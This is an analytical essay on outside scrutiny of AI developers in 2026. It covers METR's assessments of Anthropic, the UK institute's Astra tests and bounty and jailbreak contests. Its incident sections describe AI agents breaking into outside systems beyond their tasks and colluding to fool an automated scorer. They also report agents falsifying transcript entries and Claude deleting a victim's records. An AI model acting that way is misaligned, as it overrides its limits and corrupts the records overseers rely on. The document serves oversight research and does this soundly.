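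| Subject | One model's ability to speed up AI research | How fast the company was accelerating, and why |
| Anthropic's influence on the text | Could edit it, with METR approving the final version | Could redact non-public information but not change the conclusions |

The biggest change was in what METR could find out. With interface access, an evaluator can test what one model can do, but can't determine how quickly a series of unreleased models is improving or whether the improvement comes from AI, extra computing power or a new research idea. METR could have worked under the September terms for a year without getting that information.

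Access to unreleased models also changed the apparent trend. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not lastingly changed. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

Deeper access seems to have changed METR's mind as well. The team had expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration unlikely, but after seeing the internal evidence, most METR staff on the project believed that the pace had roughly doubled. Because this shift went against METR's expectations, it is fairly good evidence that the access mattered, and better evidence than a result that confirmed them would have been. However, outsiders can't see how strong the internal evidence was.

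This still isn't a controlled comparison, because the November team had several times as much time, studied a broader question and worked under different publishing terms. METR was also already inside Anthropic when it published the September summary, so the two exercises may not have been entirely separate. But the comparison does show that a well-regarded evaluator couldn't have reached the November conclusion under the September terms, whatever its motives.

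The tradeoff for readers is that almost nobody can repeat the November assessment, because the most important evidence is secret. By contrast, other people could test Opus 5.5's abilities themselves once Anthropic had released it.

Earlier attempts without inside access show how far outsiders' judgments could be from a developer's. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned Anthropic's claim of a fourfold productivity gain. On one straightforward reading, the claim meant that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post called this very unlikely. It also said, in effect, that the claim was too vague to check because it wasn't clear what Anthropic meant by the figure.

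In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and allowed for coding being only part of a researcher's job. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions, and a company whose researchers are twice as productive may still have to wait for computing power or for experiments to finish.

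Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks professionally, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong. Some informed outsiders had been less alarmed than the evidence warranted because they had discounted the company's claims, although people often assume that independent evaluators will be more alarmed than the developer. It is sensible to doubt claims nobody can check, but doing so can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

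### What Anthropic did after the assessment

McCandlish said that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions and that many of them matched his own. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy. He is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, one of the two people to whom its 2025 policy gave the final decision on such matters. He is also one of seven co-founders who would together control just over half of the shareholder votes under the structure proposed for the share sale. He therefore has an unusually large interest in the success of the company whose threshold he judges.

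Anthropic wrote in the share filing of 10 November, five days after METR's report, that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the model itself didn't meet the threshold. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction.

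The close timing of the statements makes it plausible that METR influenced the change, but doesn't show how much. Anthropic told investors on 2 November, before METR published, that it might soon cross the line. But METR had finished its work on 29 October, and Anthropic had to read the report to redact it. The company could have been responding to METR's findings, to its own newer data, or to both.

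IT之家 reports that in the filing of 2 November, Anthropic admitted it had failed in the past to notice large accelerations in its research promptly, and might do so again. Internal evaluators had far more data than anyone else and still recognised the changes late. Possible reasons include a lack of time, poor measures and a reluctance to find a problem, but the admission doesn't distinguish between them. It suggests that full access isn't enough unless someone is assigned to look for such changes.

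Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes his posts, adds that Anthropic staff must now wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop its successors, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

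Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. He had already called for a slower pace in September, while METR was still working on its assessment, so the assessment can't be the sole cause of the delay. In Gujarat, better audits changed the behaviour of plants that expected the regulator to punish them, whereas in this case the developer decided for itself what the finding required, including how long to delay training.

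### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In the speed-up case, METR produced its own estimate. It has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments. That task is narrower, but it shows more directly what an outsider adds to an internal assessment.

METR published the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other materials. Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed.

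The next case of agreement is harder to interpret. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its review that May, METR agreed with this conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. Evidence from after the model's release persuaded METR, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

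Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, questions that were too coarse, and a framing that could influence the answers. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In a hypothetical survey of 15 people, one answer is nearly 7% of the total, so even a clerical mistake can matter.

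METR's most important criticism was that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it, and that this could also be dangerous. Anthropic's argument had concentrated on full automation and left this possibility out. Six months later, METR concluded that such a speedup was probably happening. METR needed little secret information to make this criticism, because it only had to ask whether the argument covered every route to the danger.

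Other outsiders had raised a related concern without any special access. In November 2025, a critic quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong noted that, according to the Opus 4.5 system card, heavy users reported a median twofold productivity gain. The critic thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research. But an invited reviewer was better placed to get a response. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report, and published an updated review alongside the original.

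METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report. The report relied heavily on this evidence, which included internal tests, the staff survey, and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of it through other work with the company.

METR reviewed Anthropic's case on risk again in November 2026. It judged the risk to be low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high. Crossing the threshold would affect what Anthropic should do next, even though the overall risk rating stays the same.

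The outsider's contributions can be classified as follows:

| METR's work | Errors found | Gaps in the argument | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, October 2025 | None that altered the result | None that altered the result | Agreed |
| Review, May 2026 | Missing survey answer counted as negative | Weak survey, acceleration before full automation overlooked | Agreed, but on other evidence |
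| Review, November 2026 | None that altered the risk rating | Whether an early warning had gone off | Low risk, but threshold plausibly crossed |
| Speed-up assessment, November 2026 | None needed to explain the gap | Size of the speed-up and how much AI caused | Pace roughly doubled |

METR never overturned Anthropic's judgement that the current risk was low. That judgement may have been correct each time, or METR and Anthropic may share assumptions that lead them to miss the same things. The absence of a catastrophe hardly helps to decide between these possibilities, because even a risk of one in a hundred would usually produce no catastrophe.

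In its May review, METR said that it would probably reject the conclusion on the evidence supplied, which counts against the idea that it simply approves whatever it receives. The review also shows why reporting only that an outsider agreed is of little use. Readers need to know whether the developer's argument convinced the reviewer or the reviewer had to find better reasons.

### The UK institute and GPT-6 Astra

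The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and OpenAI also both examined cyber risks from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The institute tested the model before its release in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. TNW reported that Astra completed an attack on simulated targets outside the scope of its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

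OpenAI had already announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, and that it would restrict access to the model's full abilities. The institute didn't contradict this. OpenAI had rated what Astra was able to do, while the institute measured how often it went beyond its instructions. A very capable model could still stay within its instructions every time, so confirming OpenAI's rating wouldn't have shown how often Astra went beyond them.

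The 29.2% figure comes from a test with the model's filters off, so it doesn't estimate what ordinary customers would experience with them on. The test still examined the model itself more deeply, because working filters could have stopped an attack before it showed how the model tended to behave. The institute doesn't depend on OpenAI for its budget, which may have made it easier to report an embarrassing number, but it needed access to an unreleased model without its usual protections to run the test.

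OpenAI's own evaluators later found a similar weakness in GPT-6.1 Astra, the model whose release the company shelved. This shows that insiders can also find this kind of fault, but not whether they found it in the original Astra before the institute did, or how they weighed it against the value of releasing that model.

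## Who finds and discloses incidents

Several times in 2026, AI models in training or under test got into other organisations' computer systems. Most were taking tests of hacking ability, in environments that should have kept them out. These incidents are useful evidence about scrutiny because the faults were real and left records, and we can see who eventually noticed them.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | Disclosure | Time from event to disclosure |
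|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 5 and 10 days |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic reviewed old test records | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaches outside systems | January | Anthropic was gathering records for METR | 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
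| A Google model reaches outside systems | May | Press reports | Google confirmed it in September | 3 to 5 months |
| A model reaches Australia's Medicare portal | June | Report to the Australian government | 10 September | 10 to 14 weeks |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Late July | The institute reported on its own tests | Within days | Days |

The contractor Irregular, which builds and helps run hacking tests for developers, ran the tests behind the Google case and all four Anthropic cases. A Meta case also occurred in one of its tests. When several developers rely on the same evaluator, a weakness in its work can affect all of them.

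### Missed warnings at OpenAI

Hugging Face detected the July attack without access to OpenAI's systems. On 16 July, it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

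According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about activity on its own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. OpenAI told the public the day after making the connection.

But OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the hacking test whose agents would later attack Hugging Face, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down and fixed some of the weaknesses, but resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents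 were back on the internet the next day.

The follow-up fell short all three times. OpenAI said that the significance of the agents' messages wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. This could have been a failure to pass on information rather than a reluctance to find a problem. Either way, people with the best possible access saw the behaviour about six weeks before the attack and didn't prevent it.

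### Two accounts of the same attack

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day that METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research. Forlini (2026) compares the two reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
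|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | May to late July | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| Subject | Security failures, missed alerts, training, response | Agents' actions, reasoning, cooperation and concealment |
| Main explanation of the attack | Agents wanted solutions to their test | Agents wanted to learn how to fool the scorer |
| Evidence | Internal records | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers |
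| Payment | OpenAI's own work, with outside advisers | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model usage |

The accounts differ most on motive. OpenAI described the attack as cheating. Some tasks were probably impossible, and the agents went looking for solutions that Hugging Face might hold. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of finding each other, the agents could already produce a correct answer to any task. But the agents believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could make their answers look honest. OpenAI hadn't actually set up the scorer to make that check.

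A developer could address a search for answers by removing impossible tasks and hiding the solutions. Agents that work together to deceive whatever checks them would be harder to address. The reports differ partly in emphasis, though. OpenAI also described agents trying to tamper with their records, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the joint report, lists finding solutions among the agents' other reasons. In both accounts, the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

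METR and Redwood also explained how the agents cooperated. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so the others could learn from the result. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

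OpenAI could explain things that the outsiders had no chance to study. It traced the behaviour to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for using tools in unintended ways. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common during one training run. OpenAI also volunteered the embarrassing history of missed alerts, so its report was more than a defence of the company.

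The agreement with METR and Redwood covered seven questions about the agents and their test. It left out OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes, and the two nonprofits didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. They therefore couldn't check the company's explanation of why it had missed the warnings, the part of the report most relevant to how well OpenAI scrutinises its own models.

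### What limited the outsiders

Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and its gaps, and on the last visit it gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. Until then, they had worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion.

With the extra time, the researchers corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. They had assumed that a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of the agent coordinating much of the work. The team was equally independent on all three visits, so the improvement came from time and access.

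The researchers couldn't question the main model behind the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team also had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems directly.

The volume of evidence was a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the researchers had to rely on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR said it couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the team, though it had noticed no specific case. The attacking agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of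 the transcripts. All the falsified entries the team found were small experiments.

METR and Redwood said that an investigation like theirs would have been impossible in six days without AI help. But this meant they depended on the developer's product to interpret evidence about that product. They also needed OpenAI to switch off the filters that block requests about hacking. The Record reports that during Hugging Face's own investigation, safety filters on leading AI models blocked its security team's analysis, so the team had to use an open-weight model on its own machines.

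OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so METR and Redwood paraphrased some of the rest. They said OpenAI hadn't removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

METR's free usage doesn't seem to be a serious conflict of interest, because METR used it for the investigation and couldn't keep any of it. A better reason for caution is that the team admitted it didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. CrowdStrike's experts were assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so their role differed from that of investigators writing for the public.

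### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that had uncovered three incidents by the next day, the oldest from April. Anthropic had the records all along and was no more independent in July than in April, but it had not searched them for such incidents until then.

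Irregular hadn't noticed either. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines connected to the internet, and that both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Each may have assumed that the other had checked the connection. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions, so victims can't be relied on to catch incidents the way Hugging Face did.

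The July review missed some records. Anthropic found the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and those transcripts revealed the fourth incident, from January. METR contributed to this discovery only by planning to review the transcripts. Preparing for that review led Anthropic to gather its evidence more completely, although another internal search might also have found the missing records. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious.

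In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic took this at face value. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the targets were real didn't meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior until that evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had acted recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

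The same caution applies to METR and Redwood's findings about the motives of OpenAI's agents, since those findings also rely heavily on written reasoning.

Anthropic also withdrew some of its earlier reassurance. In July, it had reported that its newest model stopped attacking once it identified the target as real. In September, it said this may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most reruns. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted a victim's records, which it hadn't mentioned in July. A quick disclosure can therefore be less accurate than a later one, so speed alone is a poor measure of openness.

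Anthropic's second account was more critical than its first, but Anthropic was still assessing itself. METR's investigation provides an outside check. The agreement gives METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and conversations with employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are much better than those METR and Redwood had for the Hugging Face attack.

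### What the delays can tell us

The delay before the public learns of an incident includes the time the responsible organisation takes to notice it and the time it then takes to disclose it. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's first alert came eight days after the breach began, and OpenAI disclosed it two days later. Anthropic took roughly three months or more to notice the oldest of its first three incidents, but disclosed all three within six days of finding them. It noticed the January incident about seven months later and disclosed it within a few weeks. By the companies' own accounts, most of the delay in these cases came from slow detection.

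It isn't always clear when a company first noticed an incident. OpenAI's delay in disclosing could be counted from 26 May, when its staff first saw agents using unauthorised messages and internet access. That would make the delay before public disclosure eight weeks, although the attack on Hugging Face hadn't yet happened on 26 May.

The dates for the Google and Medicare cases don't separate the two parts. Either delay could reflect slow detection, legal caution or concealment. Legal caution is plausible because a company whose model has broken into someone's computer may face a lawsuit or a criminal investigation. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular replied when The Record asked whether victims were considering legal action or whether law enforcement had been in touch.

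OpenAI decided not to disclose at least one incident until Reuters made it public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carries a Reuters account of the incident, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI may have thought it too minor to announce, but outsiders couldn't judge that without knowing about it.

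A delay of five months in disclosing an incident doesn't prove a commercial motive, since a nonprofit with no product to sell can also take that long. On 31 August, METR (2026) published an account of two attacks on its own systems, including the theft of an access key in March. The case for rapid disclosure was weaker here because the attackers were human and METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

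OpenAI's announcement in July set off a search through old records, and all the disclosures in the table fall between mid-July and September. Older incidents therefore have longer delays almost automatically, so the table is not evidence that disclosure became faster during the year. The UK institute has no model to sell and may have had less to lose by reporting, but its tests also took place just as people had become alert to this kind of failure, so its quick report is hard to compare with the others.

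The table leaves out incidents that nobody found or disclosed, which is its biggest weakness. A developer that never checks its records could have no entries, while Anthropic has two partly because it searched so widely. The Decoder notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. Like any count of faults found, the number of known incidents is no basis for ranking developers.

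A report of finding nothing is more useful when the organisation explains where it looked, as Anthropic did for its larger search. METR also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and, by the end of August, had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during them.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Outsiders could tell slow detection from slow disclosure only if the logs recorded when each incident began, when anyone first saw signs of it, and when the victims and the public were told. Charnock and colleagues use the 2026 incidents to argue for embedded evaluators.

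## Evaluators who need no permission or have a stake against the developer

Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents without any access to OpenAI's systems. Other evaluators, such as academics, bounty hunters, rival companies and public auditors, also work without a developer's permission or gain when a developer looks bad. Most of them have a stronger reason to find faults than a commissioned evaluator, but see less of the system.

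### The face-analysis audits

The best-known uninvited audit of an AI product is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from six African and European countries. The products had overall error rates of about 6% to 12%, but the rates were 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women and under 1% for lighter-skinned men.

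The audit needed no special access because the fault was in the products' ordinary output. The companies could have made the same comparison themselves at any time.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They included the three companies that the first audit had named and two that it hadn't:

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same error, follow-up |
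|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

Public embarrassment probably made the named companies fix their products, but the evidence has gaps. The first audit didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so they might also have improved without being named. The named companies could have tuned their software to the kind of photographs in the test. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software and tested the wrong kind of task. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites the follow-up as evidence that well-publicised audits have occasionally changed deployed models.

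### The risks of testing without permission

Testing a chatbot's safeguards is riskier for the researcher than testing face analysis was, because it means trying to get forbidden answers, and the company can close the researcher's account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this work. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, the account of an artist who showed that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted work. The lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop banned users from returning.

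Researchers also risk lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get round technical protections on copyrighted material. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

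According to Longpre and colleagues, these risks reduced both the amount and the depth of research. Researchers chose milder tests, such as text instead of images, or waited for others to go first. Some shared their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. Most of the work concerned models from OpenAI, whose enforcement was often lax, and from Meta, whose Llama models researchers could run on their own machines without fear of losing an account. Uninvited scrutiny therefore tends to focus on the models that are easiest to access, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

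The evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. All of them had gone ahead with safety research, so the sample leaves out anyone the risks had deterred completely. They also stood to gain from better protection, and the artist Midjourney suspended was one of the authors.

### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company agrees not to sue anyone who does good-faith research within its disclosure rules. Those rules would typically require researchers to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under the proposal, the company would not be the only judge of good faith, a role that Meta and Anthropic had both reserved for themselves.

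The second promise, a technical safe harbour, protects researchers' accounts. A university or another trusted body could vet researchers and give them traceable access keys, or the company could run a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

A developer might worry that attackers would pose as researchers. This is a minor problem for the legal promise, since a court would judge what the person did and an attacker would fail that test. It's a harder problem for the technical promise, because the company has to decide while the suspicious activity is still going on. Vetting people in advance helps, but it brings back a gatekeeper, possibly one the developer chose. Neither promise covers criminal law, which a company can't waive, and generating some images is illegal even in a safety test.

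Few developers seem to offer researchers much protection. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the 2024 paper, none of the seven developers it covered offered comprehensive protection. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though its scope remained ambiguous.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if a third party does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no AI developer that had adopted it, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled their own programmes more tightly. OpenAI vets the members of its network of outside testers, some of whom may work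 only five to ten hours a year.

Anthropic's disclosure policy tells researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. This limit makes sense for someone who has broken into a database, where going further could expose customers' data, but it would discourage the follow-up work that shows how serious a model's strange behavior is. Anthropic also requires notice before publication, but says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

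*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 developers disclosed a policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. This was one of seven questions about monitoring after release, which also covered bounties and procedures for reporting flaws. IBM satisfied all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI satisfied none. The index measures disclosure, so a company could earn the legal point by announcing that it reserves the right to sue. Longpre, Kapoor and Klyman worked on both the safe-harbour proposal and the index, so some of the people who wanted the policy also helped to score companies on it.

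### Where to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw still has to tell somebody who can fix it. Reporting is more complicated for AI than for ordinary software because a technique that bypasses safeguards may work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

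Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. A developer that learns of a flaw also present in competitors' models has a commercial reason to fix its own model and say nothing. A researcher who reports the flaw to only one company can therefore make that company's product safer while the others remain vulnerable.

Their own system, FLARE-AI, lets a researcher fill in one form and send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. It accepts every kind of flaw, following an argument that Longpre and others had made in 2025. The form begins by asking three yes-or-no questions:

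1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next. Answering yes to the third stops the normal submission and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Only six fields are compulsory, but a researcher can fill in up to 30.

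Sending a report to several organisations gives the first developer less control over who hears about a flaw, and more people learn of it before anybody has fixed it. An easier form will probably bring in more false alarms, which each recipient will have to sort through. Security researchers reported real flaws through early versions of the form, which helped improve its wording, but nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

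Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers commented on the design, and several of the organisations involved have promised to connect to it. This does not amount to an agreement among developers to share reports with each other.

### Bounties and contests

Developers can also pay outsiders for each fault they find, which gives people a strong reason to search but directs them to whatever the developer will pay for. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the terms of the main programmes as of June 2026. A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden questions.

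| Developer | What it pays for | Who can take part | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions, security flaws | Private programme | $35,000 | Participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they joined |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5, April to June) | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | By invitation or application | $25,000 | Confidentiality covers all findings |
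| Google | Security flaws and abuse, including rogue actions by AI | Open | $20,000 | Researcher decides when, with notice |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | Open | $30,000 | After reasonable time to investigate |
| xAI | Traditional security flaws | Through HackerOne | $20,000 | After the report is closed |

The institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

Anthropic and OpenAI pay bounties for jailbreaks that enable the most dangerous kind of misuse, and they also impose the strictest secrecy. They have a good reason, since a published jailbreak could help someone get instructions for a weapon. But the public can't learn how many people tried, how long they spent or what they found unless the developer discloses it. These bounty hunters have a strong incentive to find faults but almost no independence in deciding what to publish.

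The rewards also cover a narrow range of findings. OpenAI's full prize went to the first person whose jailbreak cleared all five of its test questions, and the company could choose whether to pay smaller amounts for partial success. The programme would not have paid someone for noticing that the model deceived its users. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour and safety altogether.

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures for two tests of its jailbreak filters in early 2025. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. If such discoveries occur at random at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without one suggests, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most about one per 1,000 hours. However, the prototype was impractical because it refused far too many harmless requests.

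Anthropic then invited the public to attack an improved version for about a week. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, about $15 per hour of participants' work, and nearly all participants earned nothing. The results show that several thousand hours of skilled attack can miss a kind of fault that turns up in the next few thousand, but because the two systems differed, they don't show that the public searched better than the people in the first test.

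The company Gray Swan ran a much larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, for prizes worth about $170,000. More than 60,000 attempts, roughly 3%, succeeded. Every agent failed at least some of the time, and participants got agents to break most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. An expert team that tried each scenario once would have missed many of these failures.

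A contestant who finds one successful approach can reuse it against many agents, so the 60,000 successes don't represent 60,000 different faults. An organiser who wants variety has to pay more for new kinds of failure.

### Critics who keep score

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it has a position on the companies it grades. Its index grades each company in six areas, based on 37 indicators and the judgement of seven outside experts. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company that does careful safety work could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with that statement.

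The index is still useful because it includes the evidence behind the grades, so readers can check the grades themselves. For example, the institute praises Meta in the summary for bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but according to the detailed table, Meta's AI bounty programme is restricted to privacy and security. A reader who saw only the summary would think too highly of Meta. The mistake favours a company the institute criticises, so it looks more like ordinary error than hostility.

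### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

Rival developers have a commercial reason to find faults, and the skill and computing power that critics often lack. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Each relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the tests, and they published their results together that August.

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including ones about weapons and drugs. All the models except OpenAI's o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or go along with their delusions. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more things up. It also found that the Claude models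 were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks.

Anthropic also said that o3 was aligned as well as its own models or better in most of its tests, and OpenAI praised Claude for following the right instructions when a developer and a user disagreed. A rival trying only to win customers would have left out such praise, so including it makes the criticism more believable. The praise could also reflect the terms of the exercise, since a company that published a harsh report could expect one in return. This gives both companies a reason to be polite, as with the supervisor and worker who meet every day in Tirole's account.

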